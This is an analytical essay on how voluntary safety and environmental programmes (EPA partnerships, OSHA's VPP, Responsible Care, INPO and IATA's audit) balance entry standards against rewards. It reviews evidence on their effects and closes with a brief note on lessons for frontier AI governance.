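Coglianese and Nash attribute the difference between the two programmes to the political risk to the agency. If the EPA praises a company that then has a serious spill, the agency looks foolish or worse, and Congress may cut its budget. The risk grows with the reward, because a certificate attracts little attention, while an exemption from a rule gives environmental groups and legislators a reason to ask whether the company deserves it. The agency protects itself by demanding more of applicants, which deters more firms than the extra reward attracts.

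When the EPA proposed further exemptions for Performance Track members in 2005, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that they would reduce monitoring and oversight. Another group, the Environmental Integrity Project, joined 30 organisations in asking the agency to wait until it could show that the benefits justified the exemptions. In 2006 the EPA went ahead with one exemption, much more modest than its original proposals. Members gained little, and the programme still attracted criticism for favouring them.

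Project XL, which began in 1995, offered companies more and required more of them. The EPA would waive almost any regulatory requirement for a facility that could show it would achieve better environmental results another way. Intel avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at a plant in Arizona, which may have saved it millions of dollars. But an applicant had to negotiate with federal, state and local officials, and with environmental and community groups, before the EPA wrote a special rule for its site. Reaching a final agreement took an average of 26 months, and a study of 11 early projects put the average cost to the company at about $350,000.

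Applicants and environmentalists also disagreed about what "superior" performance meant. Companies wanted credit for doing better than the law required, even if they already did so, while environmentalists wanted them to improve on their existing performance. President Clinton had promised 50 agreements in the first year. The EPA reached the fiftieth in December 2000, five years after the launch. By then, about half of the participants were public bodies.

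Coglianese and Nash tested whether the pattern was general by rating the EPA's other voluntary partnerships in 2004 from 1 to 3 for difficulty of entry and for rewards. The three programmes that were hardest to enter all offered the largest rewards, and none of the six easiest did. Most programmes scored in the middle on both scales. The easier programmes had more members on average, but much of the difference was due to SunWise, a sun-safety programme that about 13,000 schools had joined by completing a simple form. Sustainable Futures required training and several risk assessments, and only three businesses had qualified for the relief it offered from chemical testing rules.

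This pattern comes from a small group of very different programmes. Coglianese and Nash did not adjust for how many organisations could have joined each one, and there are far more schools than makers of new chemicals. Their closest to a controlled comparison is between two awards for air quality in schools, which had the same audience and broadly similar rewards. The easier award had 54 members and the harder one had 44. The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap of ten school districts is weak evidence for a general theory.

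The ratings also measure how hard it was to apply, which can differ from how much a member had to improve. A demanding programme with a short form and a tough inspection might attract more firms than Performance Track did. Coglianese and Nash also did not observe what happens when a sponsor raises the bar for existing members. They conclude that government programmes can have high growth or high standards, but not both. This is therefore best read as a prediction about American politics. They accept that an agency could in principle offer rewards large enough to attract many firms to a strict programme, but doubt that law and politics would allow it.

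Even 33/50 fits their explanation less well than it first appears. They classify its reward as little more than a certificate, but if Innes and Sam are right, members also received fewer inspections. The programme with the easiest entry would then have offered a valuable reward that the EPA had officially ruled out. Because the EPA didn't announce this reward, critics would have had less reason to demand a higher bar in exchange.

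### A workplace programme that grew

The Voluntary Protection Programs offer a useful check from outside environmental policy. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) established them in 1982 to recognise workplaces with exemplary safety systems. The main tier, Star, has demanding entry requirements. A site must have an injury rate below its industry's average, a safety system that has been working for at least a year, and no wilful violations in the past three years. Three to five reviewers, some of them trained volunteers from other member sites, typically spend four days there interviewing workers and walking through the facility. A site that falls somewhat short can enter a lower tier, Merit, and has three years to reach the Star standard. OSHA exempts members from routine inspections but still investigates deaths, serious injuries and complaints.

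Coglianese and Nash would not expect a strict bar, a large reward and growing membership to occur together. Membership rose from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, about four times as many as Performance Track had but still a tiny fraction of the country's 8.6 million workplaces. OSHA had decided in 2003 to expand the programme and gave its regional offices annual targets for new sites, which rose from 125 in 2003 to 285 in 2007.

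After this expansion the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether members still deserved their status. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) describes 30 member sites where 32 workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA's membership files contained no record of what its regional staff had done about any of these sites. GAO learned from interviews that five sites had left voluntarily and OSHA had put five on a year's probation. Another 17 stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, and OSHA had not finished investigating the remaining three. One of the sites that stayed had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept its Star status after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

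The deaths alone do not prove that members were unusually dangerous, since their sites employed more than 885,000 people by 2008. The injury figures are more worrying. At 12% of sites, at least one three-year average injury rate exceeded the industry average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 against an industry average of 2.4. Among the sampled sites with usable data, 35% had reported a different rate from the one OSHA's reviewers later recorded. Some workers also told GAO that managers used the programme's injury targets to discourage them from reporting accidents. If so, a low rate could mean that accidents went unreported.

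OSHA defended the programme by pointing out that members' average injury rates were about half those of their industries. But it accepted only sites whose rates were already low, and it had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. It had commissioned a study from Gallup, the polling company, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody verified their answers.

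GAO did not measure the quality of oversight before the expansion, so it could not show that recruitment had caused the lapses. But recruitment and oversight probably competed for the same staff. Several regional administrators said they would struggle to expand further with the resources they had. Two regions had tried shorter reviews that covered only part of a site's safety system, but OSHA later abandoned these reviews as inadequate. In 2008 OSHA also relaxed the injury requirement, letting a site compare its latest rate with its industry's average from whichever of the past three years was most favourable.

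Star thus remained hard to enter but became easier to stay in, and a site that had deteriorated could keep its exemption from routine inspections. OSHA responded in August 2009 with a memorandum, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009), which ordered regional offices to correct the weaknesses GAO had found.

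## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies run Responsible Care themselves, whereas government agencies ran 33/50, Performance Track and the Voluntary Protection Programs. It grew out of an accident in December 1984, when gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers and the public also held the accident against companies with no connection to the plant. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, quote a Dow vice president who said that, however good Dow's own performance, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

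The industry's reputation was already poor and getting worse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little for its own reputation by acting alone.

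In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, which Canadian producers had devised. The association made the programme a condition of membership, so companies that wanted its lobbying and other services had to sign up. Its members, about 180 companies, produced most of the industry's output.

### Many practices, little proof

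On paper, Responsible Care was demanding, with ten guiding principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with the local community, pollution, chemical process safety, workers' health and safety, transport, and the handling of products after sale.

However, the codes required companies to adopt management practices without setting performance targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

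The requirements for proving progress were even weaker. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association expected members to report continued progress but told them they could move at the pace that was right for them.

The association's stated policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. This was partly because competition law often restricts how far rival firms may punish one another. The association relied instead on embarrassment. It held thousands of meetings at which companies with good records could identify those with bad ones and press them to improve. It had also recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help.

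### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested whether this was enough by studying 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's register of plants' self-reported releases. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals according to the size of the accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

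They also had to allow for the fact that big plants release more than small ones, and that some products are dirtier to make. For every narrow sector in every year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant of size s, measured by its number of employees:

E* = α + β₁s + β₂s².

A plant's relative emissions are what it released minus this prediction, put on a standard scale. A positive score means the plant was dirtier than others of its size making similar products. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

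On this measure, firms in Responsible Care in 1990 were dirtier than those outside it. They were also more likely to operate in dirty sectors, to specialise in chemicals and to have names or brands that business students recognised. Bigger and better-known firms had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, which probably explains why many of them supported the programme.

From 1990 to 1996, the average member's relative emissions improved by 0.045 less each year than a comparable non-member's. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' annual changes, but the programme was meant to speed up members' improvement.

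After 1990, the average non-member's annual rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points compared with earlier years, while the rise among members was only about 2 points. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members were also cutting emissions, but almost all of the acceleration was among firms that had not joined. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by directing outside attention to them.

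### Dirty firms joining or members relaxing

A lenient programme can end up with members that improve slowly through adverse selection or through moral hazard, where firms relax after joining because membership protects them from criticism. The distinction matters to a sponsor because a stricter entry test addresses only adverse selection.

King and Lenox's evidence of adverse selection is less direct than it appears, because most of the 1990 members of Responsible Care already belonged to the trade association when it introduced the programme. Their high pollution mostly shows what kind of firm joins a chemical trade association, rather than what kind of firm chooses Responsible Care.

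The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, since they knew what they were joining. They too were dirtier than the firms that stayed out, although the difference was smaller and only just statistically significant. But the firms that left were also dirtier than outsiders, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations. Responsible Care does not seem to have gradually lost its cleanest members, perhaps because they valued the association's other services too much to leave.

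To tell whether firms relaxed their efforts after joining, one has to compare each firm's performance before and after. When King and Lenox did this, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But the comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The study can therefore show that members were dirtier and improved more slowly than non-members, but not whether joining slowed their improvement.

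Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to belong to Responsible Care. That pressure should have no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant's pollution changes, membership is the likely reason. They also used whether the firm belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed, and how common participation was in the plant's sector.

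This first version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members emitted over 20% more air pollution per employee than similar non-members. After correction for which firms joined, the gap was about 5% or less and could have been due to chance. Most of the difference therefore came from the kind of firm that belonged, which is the best evidence of adverse selection in this case. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so even at the most favourable end the programme's benefit was very small.

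The final version, published in 2013, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and found a worse effect. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% above what it would otherwise have been. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. If this is right, members did relax their efforts, and selection was only part of the problem.

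Both versions find that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution before outside certification. They differ on whether it increased pollution, and a result that changes this much between samples warrants some caution. The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. This is a strong assumption for a programme meant to spread good practice, although the statistical checks in the first version did not contradict it.

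In that version, the dirtiest plants seem to have improved somewhat under the programme, while cleaner ones got worse. Peer pressure and advice may have helped the plants that most needed them, and companies with good records may have found they could do less without anyone noticing.

### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

Responsible Care was a response to a disaster, so accidents may be a better test of it than pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, again correcting for which firms joined, and found that membership reduced accidents. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define serious workplace accidents as those that kill at least one person or send three to hospital, and put annual accident losses in the American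 chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise the possibility that managers gave priority to the codes most closely related to Bhopal, which might explain how the same meetings, codes and self-assessments could make plants safer without making them cleaner. A plant manager with a limited budget might well have spent it on valves and alarms before scrubbers.

Companies also pay for many of their own accidents. An explosion can kill employees, destroy equipment and stop production, so a firm that learns how to prevent one has good reason to do so without any threat from the association. Routine, lawful emissions cost the firm much less. Sharing good practice should therefore work better for accidents than for pollution, even if the programme cannot punish anyone.

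The third explanation is that members put more pressure on each other over accidents than over emissions. A fire makes the news, but only someone with a good database would notice that a plant emits 10% more than its neighbour.

These findings are uncertain. The accident study used regulatory pressure on firms over their pollution to correct for differences between firms that joined and those that did not. This method assumes that the pressure had no direct effect on accidents at their plants. If it also led firms to replace old equipment, the estimate of the programme's effect would wrongly include safety gains that came from regulation. Serious accidents are also rare, so estimates of their frequency are less reliable than estimates of emissions. Still, the result is a good reason not to call the early programme useless.

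### What one firm's accident did to the others

Barnett and King measured how much chemical companies suffered for each other's accidents. They took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they compared the other firms' share price movements over five days with the movements predicted from the market as a whole.

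Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cost others in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the launch.

The timing alone would not prove much, because memories of Bhopal were fading and other things changed around 1990. Barnett and King tested for fading memories and found no significant effect. They also found that, before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association did more harm to other companies than one at a non-member. Afterwards this extra harm disappeared for all companies, so members were no better protected than non-members.

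This makes Responsible Care an unusual club, because one of its main benefits went to both members and outsiders. Investors also probably didn't treat membership as a sign of quality. If they had, members' shares should have fallen less than non-members' when another company had an accident.

Barnett and King think communication explains the change. The first of the six codes required companies to talk to the communities around their plants. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, the local city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had", although he expected some scepticism to remain. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this is only a plausible interpretation. Investors may instead have thought that new regulation was less likely.

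It is hard to say how much of the reassurance was false. If members did have fewer accidents, neighbours had some reason to worry less about explosions, but not about daily chimney emissions. A plant tour could easily reassure them about both.

King and Lenox report that some socially responsible investment funds rewarded companies for adopting standards like Responsible Care's, even though the programme's members were dirtier than average. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, policymakers called the programme effective and recommended it to other industries when there was little evidence about its results. Membership may also have helped companies in court by letting them argue that they had followed accepted practice.

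### How the bar rose

In 1994 *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified the difficulty of getting companies to act together as one of Responsible Care's weaknesses. By 1998 people in the industry were publicly calling the results disappointing, and a member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox then quantified the complaint. Barnett and King write that the programme's leadership later changed, partly because several articles suggested that the programme had not reduced members' pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that the industry resisted the research at first, then appointed new leaders, brought in outside verification and designed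 a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He cites a federal government report that described his work with Lenox as contributing directly to these changes.

King is not a neutral judge of his own influence, but the account is believable, because an association that depends on the industry's good name has a strong motive to answer a published finding that its members perform worse than other firms. The research cannot have started the process, however, since King and Lenox noted in 2000 that the programme was already moving towards outside verification. Their study probably made it harder for the association to stop halfway.

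The criticism was also possible only because federal law required non-members, as well as members, to report to the Toxics Release Inventory. Those data showed that members were dirtier than similar firms, which the companies' own reports to the association would not have revealed. King and Lenox observe that in many industries a study like theirs would be almost impossible.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date the certification requirement to 2002, while later research dates mandatory certification for all participants to 2005. The programme therefore ran for 13 to 16 years before members needed outside certification.

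A rough calculation suggests how much this delay may have added to emissions. If membership raised emissions by 15.9% across members' plants, the excess from 1990 to 2001 equalled more than a year and a half of those plants' actual emissions. If the true figure was 5%, the central estimate in the first version of the study, the excess equalled about seven months' emissions. There may also have been no excess. These figures compare members' emissions with what they would have been outside the programme. The difference would be larger if the comparison were with a strict programme that cut emissions.

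### Results since certification

The higher bar has not yet produced a clear improvement in safety. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) followed 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members, and found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

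The study doesn't prove that certification was worthless. If members had already reduced their accidents in the 1990s, auditors had less left to improve. The study had only about five years of data after the change, and accidents are rare. Some companies may also have obtained certification before 2005, which would make the comparison less clear. Still, the result gives sponsors little reason to expect that outside checks will quickly make up for a lenient start.

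One possible reason is that the new requirement made companies provide more proof without requiring them to change their practices much. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, outside auditors checked whether plants conformed to the programme's technical standards. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste, but if the standard does not set a minimum reduction, the company can pass while cutting very little.

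The evidence on pollution is more encouraging, though not conclusive. King reports that he, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found in a 2005 article that members were more likely than before to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. The article appeared in the year certification became mandatory, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the full requirement.

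The industry's own figures are much more favourable. The American Chemistry Council says that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing and almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. It also reports that members' injury and illness rate fell by more than 24% between 2017 and 2024. These figures do not adjust for differences between the companies that join and those that do not. A low rate of ordinary injuries is also weak evidence about the risk of another Bhopal, which was the public's original worry.

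The tightening did not persuade campaigners. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* used accident reports from 1990 to 2003 to argue that the programme had failed to protect the public. Most of those reports predate the reforms, so they are better evidence about the original, lenient programme than about the reformed one.

King and Lenox proposed that sanctions be imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success. These could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with access to good data. Certification brought independent certifiers into Responsible Care, but the association had no regulator that could shut a plant down, as its counterpart in nuclear power did.

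## Nuclear power and airlines: how peer pressure raised the bar

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted stricter government standards, but it also told the nuclear industry to set and police standards of its own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, two months after the commission reported.

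Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, describes how each utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, even a careful utility had reason to fear the worst-run plant in the country. Chemical companies learned much the same lesson from Bhopal, but the nuclear industry also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could order a plant to close.

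### A low first bar

INPO began without a demanding test. It took a few years to work out what its inspectors should examine and how, so utilities that joined at the start agreed to inspections whose content nobody yet knew. Every nuclear utility joined, probably because joining required little of them at first and because refusing so soon after Three Mile Island would have looked terrible. Universal membership ruled out adverse selection, but it also meant the public could not use membership to tell good plants from bad ones.

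Managers were less willing once inspectors began to criticise them. *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a World Nuclear News report on evidence INPO's leaders gave in 2010, notes that reviews by staff from other utilities were not easy to establish. It adds that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems.

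INPO asks plants for excellence and discourages its inspectors from ticking boxes. This lets the bar rise without a formal revision, because an inspector who has just worked at one of the best plants will expect more of the next one. It also leaves a lot to the inspector's judgement, which managers can dispute.

### Inspection, grades and insurance

By 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites about every two years. Each team had around 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They prepared for two weeks, spent two weeks at the site, and took another week or two to write up their findings and review them with INPO's president. Because some inspectors ran reactors themselves, managers could not easily claim that they didn't understand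 the work. The visiting inspectors also took what they learned back to their own companies.

INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, usually in November, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the delegates, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4.

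A poor grade also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer read the grades at INPO's offices and charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the utility's cover. No utility had tried this by 2010. In the worked model above, the sponsor could raise the bar further when leaving was expensive, as it was for INPO's members.

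Chief executives dominate INPO's board, but they have reasons not to go easy on each other. Utilities that share an insurer help to pay for a bad plant's losses, and all of them could expect stricter regulation after another serious accident. INPO met the NRC four times a year and was supposed to notify it of serious problems at particular plants, although the grades remained confidential.

### What INPO knew about Peach Bottom

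On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had been worried about the plant for more than two years. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's directors. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

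In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that they were concerned about supervision, accountability and the plant's "culture". They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, writes that the inspectors identified 431 shortfalls and that some staff were reading unauthorised material on duty. Pate told the chief executive that performance would not improve until he personally acknowledged the need for change. Management was so defensive when INPO presented its findings that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter about it.

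INPO inspected the plant again in October 1986, found some improvement and raised its grade to 4. About five months later, NRC's regional office heard that operators were sleeping on duty, according to the agency's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The company then investigated and heard allegations that essentially every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown. Witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

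INPO had therefore identified the cause of the trouble but missed its most alarming symptom. Its 1986 report blamed many incidents on poor supervision of the operators. But many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift, and inspectors on an announced two-week visit may see little of an ordinary night.

*Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), one of the NRC's own papers, explains that the agency ordered the shutdown after confirming information that operators had slept and had at times left the control-room area unattended. Some later accounts instead say that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown.

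All the INPO warnings that Pate's chronology records before the shutdown went to the company's top executives. It mentions no briefing of the directors' committee until 28 August 1987, nearly three years after the first warning. The regulator, the NRC, already had similar concerns from its own inspections. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 over operators' errors and warned the company's chief executive about complacency. But people living near the plant had no way of knowing that the industry's own inspectors had given it their lowest grade.

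That grade did not stop the plant from running, either. By 2010 a grade of 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown, which is the clearest sign that INPO's requirements had become stricter. But no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s, so nobody had yet tested whether INPO would insist on a shutdown.

### How long correction took

Closing the plant did not immediately change the company. At the chief executive's request, INPO assembled five industry advisers to help with the recovery, but the company sent its plan to the NRC in August 1987 without reviewing it properly with them. Later that month Pate told the directors' committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and was unlikely to. INPO inspected again in September and gave the plant another 5. When INPO's team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they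 were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and argued that INPO, as a safety organisation, had an inherent right to know the facts. After a long conversation he won access for one member of his staff.

Austin sent Pate's letter to the NRC on 29 January 1988 and commented that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, and the chief executive retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert attributes the retirement directly to INPO's criticism and links Austin's resignation to it.

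The episode is weaker evidence for confidential peer pressure than its reputation suggests. The nuclear industry remembers it as proof of INPO's power, but Pate had made similar criticisms in private for three years with little effect. Executives seem to have lost their jobs over them only after the regulator had closed the plant and the criticism had become public.

The NRC voted to let the plant restart in April 1989, more than four years after INPO's first warning. INPO could urge a company to shut down a reactor, but only the NRC could order it to. Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the agency had proposed its largest fine ever against the company, and fines of $500 to $1,000 against 33 operators. In total, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and repairs, according to Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a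 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

Other utilities also had money at stake. In July 1988, three that owned shares in Peach Bottom sued Philadelphia Electric over the shutdown, a more hostile form of peer pressure.

### Whether safety culture changed

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities about risk that guide people in an organisation when nobody is checking. NRC staff concluded that Peach Bottom had a lax culture in which people ignored problems or failed to notice them. Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* also treated leadership and culture as the main problems to fix.

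By January 1988 the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation, 12 of them as managers or supervisors. It had also formed new operating teams and begun retraining them on a simulator. The company thus changed its culture partly by changing its staff, which is slower and more expensive than producing an inspector's report.

Inattention on duty persisted in places. In November 1988, while the company was still seeking permission to restart, the NRC fined it $50,000 after finding security guards asleep or inattentive. In March 2007 the agency received allegations that guards at the plant routinely slept in the room where armed staff waited to respond to intruders. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* adds that, according to the allegations, managers at the security contractor and the plant's owner knew. Guards are not reactor operators,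 and the two episodes were twenty years apart, but in both cases the NRC first learned of the problem because somebody reported it.

The evidence that culture changed across the industry is mostly indirect. A fall in unplanned shutdowns, for example, could reflect more careful operators or better equipment. INPO's inspectors assess culture at every site, so they could probably judge whether it changed better than anyone else, but outsiders cannot examine the site-by-site results.

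### How much of the improvement was due to INPO

In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63% of the electricity it could have produced. By 2010 the figure was about 91%. The average reactor went from around seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its former level. These figures come from a World Nuclear News report of evidence given by Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, who had an obvious interest in presenting them favourably.

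Output is mainly a commercial measure. The other two figures are more closely related to safety, but none of the three measures the risk of a meltdown. The United States had no partial meltdown at a commercial plant between Three Mile Island and 2010, but that offers only limited reassurance. About 100 reactors ran for 30 years, or roughly 3,000 reactor-years. If the true risk were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

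Other things changed besides INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, manufacturers improved equipment, and operators gained decades of experience. From the late 1990s many states introduced competition into their electricity markets, which made an idle reactor more expensive for its owner. Since every utility had joined INPO, there was no comparison group for estimating how much improvement these changes would have produced on their own.

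A useful study would compare plants that narrowly received a poor grade with similar plants that narrowly avoided one. If the first group later improved faster, some of the improvement could be credited to the grading system. But researchers cannot do this while the grades are secret. They also have no public record of plant safety as useful as the emissions data King and Lenox had.

INPO very likely made plants safer. It spread knowledge between utilities that had kept to themselves, and at Peach Bottom it helped force out managers who had ignored repeated warnings. But nobody can say how much of the industry's improvement it accounts for. William Reilly, who had launched 33/50 at the EPA, heard Ellis's evidence in 2010 as co-chair of the commission on the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. He praised INPO as a complement to government regulation, "not a substitute" for it.

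### The airlines' audit

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, introduced its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) as a voluntary programme in 2003 and later made it a condition of membership. IATA lobbies for its members, as the American Chemistry Council does, whereas Ellis said that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. But IATA had a working audit before it made participation compulsory, whereas the chemical association made participation compulsory first and added an audit later.

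By May 2026, according to IATA (2026), the audit manual contained 916 standards, and 449 airlines were on the register of those that had passed. Of these, 94 were not IATA members, so they did not need the audit for membership. Some probably took it to reassure larger airlines that might sell seats on their flights.

A register of airlines that passed the audit can't show how hard it is to pass. We would also need to know how many airlines failed, and how many left IATA when the audit became compulsory. If hardly any failed or left, IATA either set the bar near what its members were already doing or, much more impressively, gave the weaker ones enough time and help to reach it.

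Audited airlines have fewer accidents. *IATA Highlights Safety Margin of Audited Carriers*, from 50SkyShades, gives accident rates for 2010 to 2015, and *IOSA Carriers Lead Safety in IATA's 2024 Annual Report* gives them for 2024. The second is from ASQS, which sells safety software to airlines. The 2025 rates come from IATA itself.

| Period | Accidents per million flights, audited airlines | Accidents per million flights, other airlines | Ratio |
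|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–14 | 1.48 | 4.99 | 3.4 |
| 2015 | 1.14 | 3.23 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.70 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 2.6 |

Avionews' *IATA (2). IOSA and regional highlights and safety in Africa* gives an even higher ratio, 4.3, for a year when the register had 381 airlines. Some of this variation is chance, because accidents are rare. There were only 51 worldwide in 2025, so the data for that year are consistent with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.5 and 4.5. IATA also revises its data. The 2024 rates in the table do not match the numbers of accidents and flights it now gives for that year, so the apparent widening of the gap in 2025 may not be real.

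### Whether the audit makes airlines safer

The gap does not prove that the audit improves safety, although IATA treats it as proof. The airlines that pass would probably be safer anyway, because they tend to be large companies with newer aircraft and experienced maintenance staff, and many come from countries with strict aviation regulators.

Aircraft type alone does not explain the difference. Among turboprops, propeller aircraft that often serve short routes, IATA reports that its members averaged 0.12 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) per million flights from 2019 to 2023, compared with 1.21 for the whole industry. But differences in wealth or home regulators between members and other airlines could still account for this gap.

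A rough calculation from published figures suggests that in 2025, audited airlines outside IATA had about six accidents per million flights, more than double the rate for airlines with no audit. IATA counted 30 accidents among audited airlines and 21 among its members. Nearly all members are audited, so about nine of the accidents were at audited non-members. The accident rates imply that audited airlines made about 30.6 million flights and members about 29.2 million, which leaves roughly 1.4 million for audited non-members.

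This group had an unusually bad year in 2025. The same subtraction gives one accident in 2023 and one in 2024. If these airlines flew about as much in those years, their rate over the three years was about 2.6, close to the 2025 rate for unaudited airlines. This calculation is fragile because it relies on a small difference between two large, rounded numbers and on only 11 accidents. Still, the good record of audited airlines comes overwhelmingly from IATA members, and it is not clear that audited airlines outside IATA share it.

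A stronger test would compare each airline's accident rate before and after its first audit. It would work best with members that took the audit only because IATA required it, since they did not choose it as part of a wider effort to improve. If their accident rates then fell faster than those of similar airlines outside IATA, researchers could credit the audit with the difference.

A pass also doesn't guarantee that a particular flight will be safe. The deadliest crash of 2025 killed 241 people on board an aircraft operated by Air India, an IATA member. One crash is weak evidence of the audit's overall effect, but it illustrates how much risk can remain at an airline that has passed.

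Governments may rely on the audit as well. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* examines whether airline associations' safety programmes fill gaps in government regulation, complement it or crowd it out. Crowding out would do the most harm in countries with weak aviation authorities. There, the audit may be the most serious inspection an airline faces, and governments may use it as an excuse not to build a better regulator.

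### Applying the lessons to AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power and make recommendations to AI industry consortia and national regulators. They argue that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both sectors, and that voluntary programmes can help with AI by using developers' expertise and resources. They also want these programmes to reduce risks without overburdening firms.

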